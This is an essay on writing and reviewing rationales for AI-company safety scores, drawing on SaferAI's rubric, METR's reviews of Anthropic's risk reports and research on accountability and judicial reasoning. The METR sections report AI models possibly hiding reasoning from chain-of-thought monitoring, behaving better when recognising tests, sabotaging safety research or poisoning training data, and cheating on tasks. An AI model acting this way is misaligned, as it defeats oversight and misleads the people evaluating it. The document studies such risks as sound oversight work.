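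OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but none of the Anthropic passages in the table gives the size of a harm. SaferAI's checklist suggests deaths and economic damage as measures, so this difference is relevant to the criterion and can justify a different score.

The case for 10% is stronger than it first appears. SaferAI wants the risk tolerance kept separate from the indicators a company uses to detect risk. It already counts Anthropic's capability thresholds as such indicators under criterion 2.2.1.1, where they earned 50%. Without them, the only evidence left for criterion 2.1.1.1 is the undefined phrase "acceptable levels", which fits "barely acknowledged" quite well.

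But Google DeepMind got 10% with its own capability thresholds, which SaferAI also treated as an implicit tolerance. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" and harm at "severe scale", but the framework doesn't define severe harm. The framework also sets no criteria for accepting misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold at least specifies who could do what with the model's help. If SaferAI counts thresholds for both companies, Anthropic's deserve somewhat more credit.

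So 25% seems slightly better than the other two scores. An assessor should record this doubt and say what would change the score. The policy would deserve 50% if it stated how many deaths Anthropic would consider unacceptable. It would deserve 10% if SaferAI stopped counting capability thresholds under this criterion, but SaferAI would then have to rescore the other companies too.

### Three rationales for the same 25%

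These example rationales are invented, but the policy passages they cite are real. The sentences that most strengthen or weaken the rationales are in bold.

A weak rationale:

> **Anthropic partially addresses risk tolerance, but the details are sparse.** The policy could be clearer about what level of risk is acceptable.

The first sentence only repeats the anchor. If "Anthropic" were replaced with "Microsoft", which also got 25%, a reader wouldn't notice anything wrong. The sentence cites no passage a reader could check and gives no reasoning they could dispute.

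A one-sided rationale:

> Anthropic promises to "keep risks below acceptable levels" and uses the same phrase about its safeguards, but does not define "acceptable" in either place (executive summary). **A company that does not say how much risk it accepts has no risk tolerance.** Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones (page 13, footnote 17).

This rationale looks much better, and its references are accurate. But it leaves out the capability thresholds, which are the only reason to give Anthropic more than 10%. The bold sentence also infers that the company lacks something because the policy omits it, and if that sentence were true, it would support a score of 0%. The last sentence raises a fair concern, but SaferAI already counts that footnote against Anthropic under criterion 2.2.3, which covers whether a company's safeguards keep risk below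 its tolerance.

A sound rationale, in which the search is also invented:

> Criterion 2.1.1.1 ("for all risks"), Responsible Scaling Policy version 2.2, May 14, 2025. No other documents count.
>
> Anthropic promises to "keep risks below acceptable levels" (executive summary). A search of the whole policy for "acceptable", "tolerance", "deaths" and "damage" found no definition of that level. This does not show whether Anthropic has an unpublished one.
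>
> **The best argument for 50% is that the capability thresholds describe dangerous scenarios (CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, page 16), and the rubric accepts scenarios.** **But they do not say how much harm would be too much, as OpenAI does at 50%.** **A score of 10% would be too low because CBRN-3 states who could do what with the model's help, while Google DeepMind, at 10%, refers to "uplift in reference scenarios".**
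>
> Confidence is moderate, and 50% is the likeliest alternative. **A stated limit on deaths or economic damage would raise the score to 50%.**

A reader who disagrees with this rationale can look for a definition that the search missed, argue that OpenAI's figures should count for less, or ask why a scenario without a death toll is not enough. The weak rationale allows none of these objections, and the one-sided rationale would leave a reader unaware of the evidence for a higher score.

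The sound version is just under 150 words. At that length, SaferAI's 780 scores would take about 115,000 words before any suggestions for improvement, compared with the roughly 100,000 it wrote in total. Some of that length is repetition. Assessors need to state the version and the list of documents only once per company, and they could make the comparison with neighbouring scores once per criterion, with a sentence on where each company falls.

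### How much does one level matter?

If a criterion has weight *w* in the total, raising its score from 25% to 50%, or from 50% to 75%, raises the total by 25*w* percentage points. The smaller steps nearer the ends of the scale add 15*w* or 10*w*.

To find *w*, multiply the weights at each level of SaferAI's rubric. Risk analysis and evaluation is 25% of the total, setting a risk tolerance is 35% of that, defining the tolerance is 80% of that, and 2.1.1.1 is one of three equal parts:

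*w* = 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.80 × 1/3 ≈ 0.023

Raising Anthropic's score from 25% to 50% would therefore add 25 × 0.023, or about 0.6 points, to its total of 34%. Lowering it to 10% would subtract about 0.35 points. OpenAI is roughly one point behind, so Anthropic would stay first either way.

The same change has a much larger effect on scores further down the rubric. Anthropic's score for setting a risk tolerance would almost double, from 7% to 13%. Its score for risk analysis and evaluation would rise from 21% to 23%, which would break a three-way tie with Google DeepMind and xAI. The dispute therefore matters to anyone writing about how companies set risk tolerances, though someone who quotes only the total can ignore it.

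A 25-point step on one criterion can change the order of two companies in the ranking when 25*w*, where *w* is the criterion's weight, is larger than the gap between their scores. If the gap is one point, *w* must exceed 4%. Only two of SaferAI's 65 criteria weigh that much, at 5% each. They are the criterion on covering known risks, which contained the Amazon error, and the one on justifying which risks a framework leaves out.

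When two companies' scores are close, a criterion with little weight can change their order. SaferAI gives xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, but averaging their published dimension scores gives 16.0% for xAI and 15.5% for NVIDIA. Lowering xAI's score on criterion 2.1.1.1 from 50% to 25%, because it has set no risk tolerance for loss of control, would reduce its average to about 15.4%. That might put xAI behind NVIDIA, but the dimension scores are rounded to whole numbers, so xAI may not be ahead even before the change.

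Scoring one company inconsistently can affect the rankings more than changing a principle for every company. Suppose SaferAI decided that a detailed capability threshold deserves 50% on 2.1.1.1, and that all five companies now at 25% qualify. Each would gain about 0.6 points, and none would overtake a company now ahead of it. But if an assessor raised Amazon's score and forgot Microsoft's, Amazon would pull ahead of Microsoft, with which it is now tied at 18%.

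## How a reviewer tests whether a score is defensible

A reviewer could accept Anthropic's 25% for risk tolerance and still reject the one-sided rationale for it, because that rationale's main sentence would justify 0%. Judging a score wrong is different from judging that the reasons given don't support it. A wrong score has to change, but an unsupported one may be right, so the assessor should look for better reasons and change the score only if there are none.

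A score can also be well supported but wrong. An assessor could have justified a high transparency score by accurately quoting xAI's promise to share evaluation results, but the company then released Grok 4 without a model card.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the risk ratings that Anthropic gives its own models. Anthropic is the assessor in these cases, and its rationale is a long report. For each major claim, METR separately rates how clearly Anthropic presents the evidence, how well the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it, using evidence from any source. These are the results for the main claim in three of the reviews:

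| Review | Anthropic's rating | Did METR agree? | Did the report support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Yes, with some significant issues |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Partly, as several subclaims were weak |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | Yes | No |

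*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first full case that the risk of sabotage was very low. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by corrupting safety research. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and sample data from Anthropic's tests. They also sent written questions and interviewed one employee. Their main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without writing down any reasoning that would reveal them.

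Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

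For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Opus 4.6, the reviewers again read an unredacted version of the report and asked more than two dozen questions. They doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for harmful goals, were sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. They also thought the report had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already partly resolved.

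METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was the most critical of the three. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in a key field.

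METR's labels can make this criticism look less serious than it was. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, so the May review has no critical issues even though METR found the evidence inadequate. The reviewers acknowledge that they might have called some issues critical if they had lacked outside evidence. A reader who counts critical issues learns whether METR agrees with the rating, but could easily mistake the count for an assessment of the rationale.

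A reviewer can also accept one score in a report and question another. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agree that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but think it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Does the source say what is cited?

A reviewer starts testing a rationale by checking the facts they can look up. A reader of SaferAI's Amazon rationale could find the error on page 2 of the framework, but many company risk reports cite sources that outsiders cannot see.

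In the survey about Opus 4.6, five of the 16 employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Three said the model would likely be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted all five, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

In March, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers and called Anthropic's wording a minor issue. While preparing the next review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 reassuring answers and one missing answer. METR then called the misreporting a significant issue. Even then, its reviewers saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

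A reviewer can also check whether different parts of a report make the same claim. In the summary of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says Opus 4.6 is "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields, but the passage METR quotes from the section itself says only that the model is "not at (or very close to)" that point. The second claim is weaker, so someone who reads only the summary would think the report claims more than that passage does.

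Some corrections make a company's model look safer but its report look less reliable. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious task unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

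### Does the evidence bear on the anchor?

An accurate citation can be irrelevant to the score. In its 2025 report, Anthropic argued that people could easily trick Opus 4 into ignoring its safeguards, and treated this as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that the two have little to do with each other.

The survey had a similar problem. It asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, while the rating was about the risk of catastrophe from automated research. Getting from one to the other takes at least two further assumptions:

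- AI cannot speed up research dangerously unless it fully automates it. METR disagreed, because AI could run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.
- AI research is likely to become automated before other dangerous kinds, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably true but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

The survey result could therefore be accurate and still not support the rating. A reviewer can find such gaps by writing the evidence next to the anchor and asking what else would have to be true for the evidence to meet it.

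This is harder when a rating has no clear anchor. Anthropic's summary does not explain the difference between "very low" and "very low but not negligible". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies generally do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or refute. METR had requested a claim of this kind, a statement of the abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally specific enough to test. This was one of the issues METR dropped after Anthropic's March revision.

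### Did the assessor look for contrary evidence?

Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. If each of the 11 employees who gave reassuring answers had a one in ten chance of having also misunderstood the question, following up with everyone would have found about one such mistake on average. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but people may find it harder to insist on a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

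The survey's wording was also slanted. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", and METR recommended more neutral wording.

Reviewers can look for contrary evidence themselves. While measuring what the models could do, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software for the two models and checked for cheating differently. Still, METR treated the cheating, along with other misbehaviour, as a sign that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed similar problems.

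If a reviewer finds contrary evidence that the assessor could easily have found but didn't mention, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the rest of the search, even without proving that the evidence changes the score.

### Would the same evidence fit the next score?

The lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who all thought the chance was 1% would have produced the same result as fifteen who all thought it was 40%. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

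To test a rubric score, the reviewer can cover it up and ask which anchors the quotations fit. If they fit both 25% and 50%, the rationale also needs a reason to choose one over the other. The sound rationale for Anthropic's 25% gave one by pointing out that OpenAI, which scored 50%, specifies how much harm counts as severe.

Thresholds make this test more important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

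Unless an estimate of 1.97 is very precise, the true value could be above or below 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to 2. An assessor could instead write "about 2, slightly more likely below than above", if the evidence suggests that.

### Did the assessor apply the same standard to others?

SaferAI's reviewers can compare twelve companies on the same criterion, but METR reviewed one company at a time, so it compared Anthropic's reports with each other. In the 2025 report, Anthropic's conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at a large scale, because weaker safeguards at such a developer could give the model more opportunities for sabotage. METR noticed that the report on Opus 4.6 omitted this condition, and asked Anthropic to restore it.

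Reviewers can also compare ratings within a report. Anthropic's February report rates the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research as "very low". The sabotage section is 45 pages long and the automated research section is 5, according to the table of contents. Showing that a model is incapable of something may take fewer pages, but the lower rating also had weaker support, according to METR's reviews, so a reviewer could reasonably ask Anthropic what evidence justified leaving out "not negligible".

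### Would the score survive without its weakest evidence?

Reviewers first have to work out whether a score depends on all of its evidence or only some of it. Suppose three independent arguments support a score, and each has an 80% chance of being sound. If the score needs all three, the chance that it has adequate support is 0.8³, or about 51%. If any one of them is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. In 2025, METR complained that Anthropic often did not say which evidence was critical, so readers could not easily tell which case applied.

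The reviewer can then remove the weakest item and score again. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 considered eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. METR thought the arguments about three of them relied too heavily on the alignment tests it doubted. These three were quietly doing worse work on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and sabotaging government decisions. METR "mostly agreed" that these three contributed little risk, and fully agreed about the other five. The overall rating still held, although the one weak item had affected three parts of the argument.

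The rating for automated research did much worse on this test because its main evidence, the survey, was also its weakest. Without the survey, METR had to rely on other evidence, mostly from outside the report.

### Can a reviewer supply better reasons?

METR kept Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research but relied on different evidence. American courts reviewing a government agency's decision usually cannot uphold it on grounds the agency did not rely on.

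The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had issued an order preventing a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The SEC based the order on existing court rulings about managers' duties. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order. The SEC's lawyers offered other reasons, but the Court would not uphold the order for reasons the SEC had not originally relied on, and it sent the case back.

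The SEC then reached the same result for the managers, this time based on its own experience and the purpose of the law it was applying. In 1947 the Court upheld this second order because its reasons, unlike those in the first, supported the result. The Court explained that a court must judge an agency's decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency".

The Court treats agencies differently from lower courts. A higher court can uphold a lower court's correct decision for a new reason, because both courts answer the same legal questions. But Congress gave certain judgements to the SEC, and a court that invented reasons for the SEC would be making those judgements itself. Similarly, a reviewer who rewrites a rationale becomes a second assessor whose reasons nobody has checked.

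The rule does not fit AI risk scores perfectly, because readers of METR's reviews want to know both whether a model is dangerous and whether Anthropic argued well. METR gives a separate rating for each. Organisations could copy this by sending an unsupported score back to the assessor and publishing the reviewer's own view next to it. A reviewer who thinks the risk is higher than the score suggests should not have to wait for a better rationale before warning readers.

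The *Chenery* rule is especially useful when evidence appears after a decision. Months of public use without a catastrophe are some evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe to release, but Anthropic did not have it at the time. If the company uses a similar survey to assess a much more capable model, Opus 4.6's record will not make the survey any better.

### How reliable are reviewers?

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested how consistently people rate reasoning. In the study, 15 people rated 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems, using a rubric based on the American standards for intelligence analysis. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when ratings differ mainly because some reports are better than others, and close to 0 when they differ mainly because of who rated them.

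Individual ratings had poor reliability, even though the raters were trained and had practised applying the rubric together. Averages across several raters had good to excellent reliability. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per report and expect real intelligence problems to be harder to rate than their invented ones.

The benefit of averaging follows a standard formula. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, and raters make independent errors, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of:

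*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For example, if one rater has a reliability of 0.40, three raters together have 0.67 and five have 0.77. The formula doesn't hold if the raters discuss a report before rating it or all read the same persuasive summary. Like kappa, reliability doesn't measure accuracy.

This result probably applies better to some tests than to others. One careful reviewer should be enough to check whether a page contains a quotation. Reviewers are more likely to disagree about whether evidence fits an estimate of 25% better than one of 50%, so an organisation that can only occasionally assign three reviewers should use them for that judgement.

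### Reading the rationale first or scoring blind

A reviewer who reads the rationale first knows where to look, but also knows what the assessor concluded. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, tested how such knowledge affects fingerprint experts. They gave each of five experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged a match years earlier, and said the pair came from a famous case in which the FBI had wrongly declared a match. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. Five people is a very small sample, but those four were contradicting their own earlier judgements of the same prints.

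In a larger experiment, *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) sent journal reviewers one of two versions of an invented medical study. Both versions had the same methods and deliberate errors, but only one reported that the treatment made a difference. About 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other. Reviewers of the positive version also found fewer of the errors, 0.41 on average compared with 0.85.

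The reviewers seem to have checked the paper less carefully when they liked its result. Someone who reviews an AI risk score could do the same if the score matches their opinion of the company. A reviewer who thinks Amazon does little about safety may not check whether its framework really omits the risks listed as missing.

Reading the rationale first can still work well. In the web-search experiment by Kutlu and colleagues, reviewers who saw a label and its supporting excerpt corrected most of the errors. They were checking a short excerpt for an obvious mismatch, which is easier than deciding whether a whole framework deserves 25% or 50%.

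A reviewer who scores blind reads the rubric and the company's documents and gives a score before seeing the assessor's score and rationale. SaferAI's two reviewers instead checked rationales that already listed nuclear and radiological risks as missing from Amazon's framework, although the heading of its first threshold contains both words. A blind reviewer would have had to compile the list of missing risks from the framework itself, and would have been more likely to notice the heading.

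Blind scores also show how often two people agree before either can influence the other. If the reviewer gives 50%, reads the rationale and moves to 25%, the reviewer should record on the form which passage or argument caused the change. A passage the reviewer had overlooked is a good reason to change the score. If the reviewer cannot name a passage or argument, the assessor's score alone may have swayed them.

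The main drawback of blind rescoring is the time it takes. At 20 minutes per score, a random 10% of SaferAI's 780 scores would take 26 hours. Blind reviewers also usually know which company they are scoring, so rescoring doesn't remove the effect of reputation.

A report of more than 100 pages would be hard to score blind, but METR could record a provisional rating from the evidence before reading anyone else's verdict. In both the 2025 and March 2026 reviews, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review while METR was still working. The drafts may have helped METR find problems, but because METR saw them, its agreement with Anthropic's internal reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between reviewers who worked separately.

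### Who chooses the reviewer?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, contains the company's rules for external review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission, has had to approve the choice.

Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and should have reasons to be candid. For example, their income and reputation should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

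The policy requires an external review only if both of these conditions hold:

- Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version of the risk report leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions.

The first condition is a weakness because it depends on Anthropic's own score. If the company wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, the policy does not require the review that might catch the mistake. The trust can ask for a review even when the policy does not require one, but thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Anthropic has sought some reviews voluntarily.

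When the full procedure applies, the reviewers receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they have 30 days to comment. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

METR had less freedom in its two reviews of Opus 4.6, because Anthropic could veto the publication of both. Anthropic kept that right for an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who wrote it, say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change any conclusions. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start, and readers cannot tell whether this happened.

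METR (2026) received no payment for testing Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. METR's reviewers say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

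METR can therefore examine Anthropic's evidence much more closely than before. Outsiders still cannot check much of METR's own evidence, so they have to trust its judgement, which makes its independence more important.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers who live with or are in relationships with its employees, but don't mention friends or shared offices.

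METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate when Anthropic could have blocked the review, which suggests that METR was willing to criticise the company. But it accepted the overall risk rating in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may have been reluctant to disagree. To help find out which, the trust could choose a second reviewer without a suggestion from Anthropic and have that reviewer rate the same evidence before seeing METR's conclusions.

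## When a rationale defends a score it did not produce

A rationale can support a score without being the reason the assessor chose it. Assessors are rationalising when they settle on a score for some other reason, such as to please a manager or because of the company's reputation, and then look for evidence to support it.

### Agreeing with the audience

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested whether people conform to an audience whose views they know. They asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The experimenters described this participant as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Some people wrote down their thoughts before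 giving an opinion, and the rest did so afterwards.

Among participants who wrote first, those who were anonymous averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal. Those expecting a liberal partner averaged 5.5, and those expecting a conservative partner averaged 4.4.

People who gave their opinion before writing hardly shifted. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to adopt the partner's view almost automatically. Adopting it seems to have taken some thought. The shift also shrank when the researchers accounted for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had written. People had apparently tried to see the issue as their partner would, found reasons that fitted, and then formed an opinion from those reasons.

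Requiring the reasons first may not prevent rationalisation. Suppose an assessor knows that the person who will question the scores thinks xAI is reckless. The assessor may read xAI's safety framework with that in mind, honestly notice more gaps, and so give a lower score. The rationale did produce the score in this case, but knowing the questioner's opinion influenced the rationale.

A Virginia Tech thesis, *The social context of accountability* (1994), tested whether this makes ratings less accurate. 191 women rated an interviewer's performance, and half heard that a supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Those who heard this and expected to be held accountable gave lower ratings than the other groups, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate. Accountable raters who did not know the supervisor's view were supposed to think more carefully than the rest, but there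 was no sign that they did.

The evidence is mixed. In an earlier thesis from the same university, *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), students expected to justify their ratings to one of their own professors. Results from a control group for shifts in judgement raised doubts about Tetlock's conclusions. The raters seemed preoccupied with possibly having to give someone a bad rating.

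Conformity is hard to detect in a single rationale, because the reasons may be accurate and sincere. Tetlock told Government Executive that some people make "elastic-band shifts", moving towards an audience's view and returning to their own once the audience has gone. An organisation could therefore check for conformity by asking assessors to rescore a few items anonymously some weeks later. If the anonymous scores for xAI are consistently higher than the signed ones, the audience is a likely cause.

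Hiding the reviewer's opinion from assessors would be difficult because organisations that score AI companies publish their opinions with every edition. They could instead wait until the assessor has submitted the scores, then choose a reviewer at random from people who disagree about the company. Rewarding accuracy may help too. In *The social context of accountability*, raters who expected both feedback on their justifications and a reward for accurate ratings did not think less carefully after hearing the supervisor's view. This result was unexpected, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

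### Panels with several audiences

Members of the same panel can also conform to different people. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 experiment, simulated a meeting at which staff from several advertising agencies predicted how much consumers would like 12 advertisements. The staff had already judged the advertisements privately and now received research data. Expecting to justify their predictions made research and account staff, whose managers tend to favour numbers, rely more on the data. It made creative staff, whose managers tend to favour empathy and personal judgement, rely on the data less.

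A panel on AI risk might include a lawyer, a machine learning researcher and a campaigner, each with colleagues who will read the result. If all three have to justify their grades, the lawyer may give more weight to binding commitments and the researcher to experiments, so their grades may end up further apart than if they had graded in private. Readers could at least see the split in the written reasons, since each panelist would keep citing one kind of evidence.

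Accountability also made the advertising staff more confident, regardless of how accurate they were. In several of the experiments with students, it lowered confidence, possibly because the students faced an unfamiliar task, while the staff could use a way of judging that their department already approved of.

### Defending a score already given

Tetlock and colleagues also rated the complexity of people's written thoughts on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave a thought a 1 if the writer saw only one side of the issue, and a higher score if the writer recognised several sides and connected them. The table shows the average scores for people who answered anonymously and for people who expected to face a partner whose views they did not know.

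| | Anonymous | Accountable to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote thoughts before giving an opinion | 1.56 | 2.05 |
| Wrote thoughts after giving an opinion | 1.64 | 1.39 |

Accountability made people think in more complex ways if they had not yet committed to a position, and in simpler ways if they had. The researchers call the second effect defensive bolstering. People who have taken a position and will have to defend it spend their effort finding reasons they are right.

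Bolstering can be expensive as well as one-sided. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. An organisation that publicly gave a company a high score last year is in a similar position when new evidence about the company looks bad.

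A rationale written to defend a score usually leaves out the evidence against it, even where the evidence is known to be mixed. For example, the rationale for Anthropic's 25% on risk tolerance left out the capability thresholds that supported a higher score. Asking for reasons before the score helps, but this order still left people open to conformity, so assessors should also write for a reader whose opinion they don't know. Bringing in a new assessor for later editions also helps, though it loses the first one's experience.

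### What judges leave out of their reasons

Judges routinely write reasons for their decisions, and they are supposed to set aside their feelings about the people involved. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the defendant and whether the defendant had certain legally irrelevant characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges affirmed the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics. The study had only 32 judges, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Each judge spent 55 minutes on the case, so haste is unlikely to explain the result.

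The influence that a rationale omits may be a source the rules forbid citing rather than a bias. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgement, and most have said in surveys that precedent matters little to them. *Precedents and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2021) found that precedent nevertheless seemed to influence them considerably. They spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, but rarely mentioned those cases in their reasons. SaferAI's rule that only a company's safety framework counts could have the same effect. An assessor who remembers an impressive research paper can't cite it, but may still read an ambiguous commitment more generously because of it.

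### Does writing reasons first reduce the bias?

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested this with 145 Chinese judges. They read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she acted in legitimate self-defence or committed manslaughter. Some also read two details that should have made no difference to the case: she was an official, and the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would deal with separately.

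Some judges decided straight away, some wrote reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before deciding. The table shows the average sentence in years.

| Procedure | No bribe | Bribe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided straight away | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Waited a minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons removed about three-quarters of the difference, and so did waiting a minute. This suggests that having to think helped the judges and that the writing itself added little. In a second case, some judges read that a thief had a previous conviction, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. The conviction added roughly a year under all three procedures, so writing reasons did not just make judges ignore whatever they had read about the defendant.

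The groups were small, and the reduction in bias was only marginally significant for writing and just missed marginal significance for waiting. Conviction rates did not show the same clear pattern. But another of Liu's experiments supports the result, and because all its judges wrote reasons, it isolates the effect of writing them before or after the verdict. The case involved a poor man who had injured somebody while taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. The law required him to pay compensation that he could hardly afford. Judges who wrote their reasons first awarded an average of 183,490 yuan, compared with 138,402 for those who gave the verdict first. They were also less confident (56% compared with 69%).

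This is better evidence for putting reasons first than the quiz experiments provided, but the effect is an improvement only if the judges should have followed the law rather than their sympathy. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four experiments on cases where law and fairness conflict. According to a Bar-Ilan University summary, written justifications made decisions more formalistic. Requiring a rationale might similarly make assessors apply an AI risk rubric more literally. That would help if an assessor's doubts about a company come from its reputation, but it would do harm if the company has satisfied the checklist without becoming safer.

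The published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), adds an experiment in which judges delegated the writing, as some judges do to their clerks. Delegation reinforced the bias. A junior researcher who has to write the rationale for a score that a director has already chosen is in a similar position to the clerk. A researcher who finds the score hard to defend cannot change it, and the director then reads a competent argument for what the director already believed.

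### How to justify a biased score

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how judges justify decisions shaped by improper influences. The judges in their experiments interpreted legal standards and concepts strategically, adjusted their findings on whether a law applied, found or denied causation, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

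An assessor has close equivalents to most of these. The words "limited" and "decent" in SaferAI's anchors, for example, can both fit the same passage. An assessor can count a footnote as a commitment for one company and as an aside for another. Each choice may be defensible, so a reviewer who reads one rationale at a time has nothing to object to.

The pattern appears when somebody compares rationales across companies. If the assessor reads vague wording generously for Google DeepMind and strictly for Meta, the two rationales are inconsistent even though each is acceptable alone. A stronger test is to give another assessor the same passages with the company names removed. This works for short extracts on narrow criteria but works badly for whole frameworks, because anyone who knows the field will recognise a document that mentions capability thresholds such as CBRN-3.

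### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

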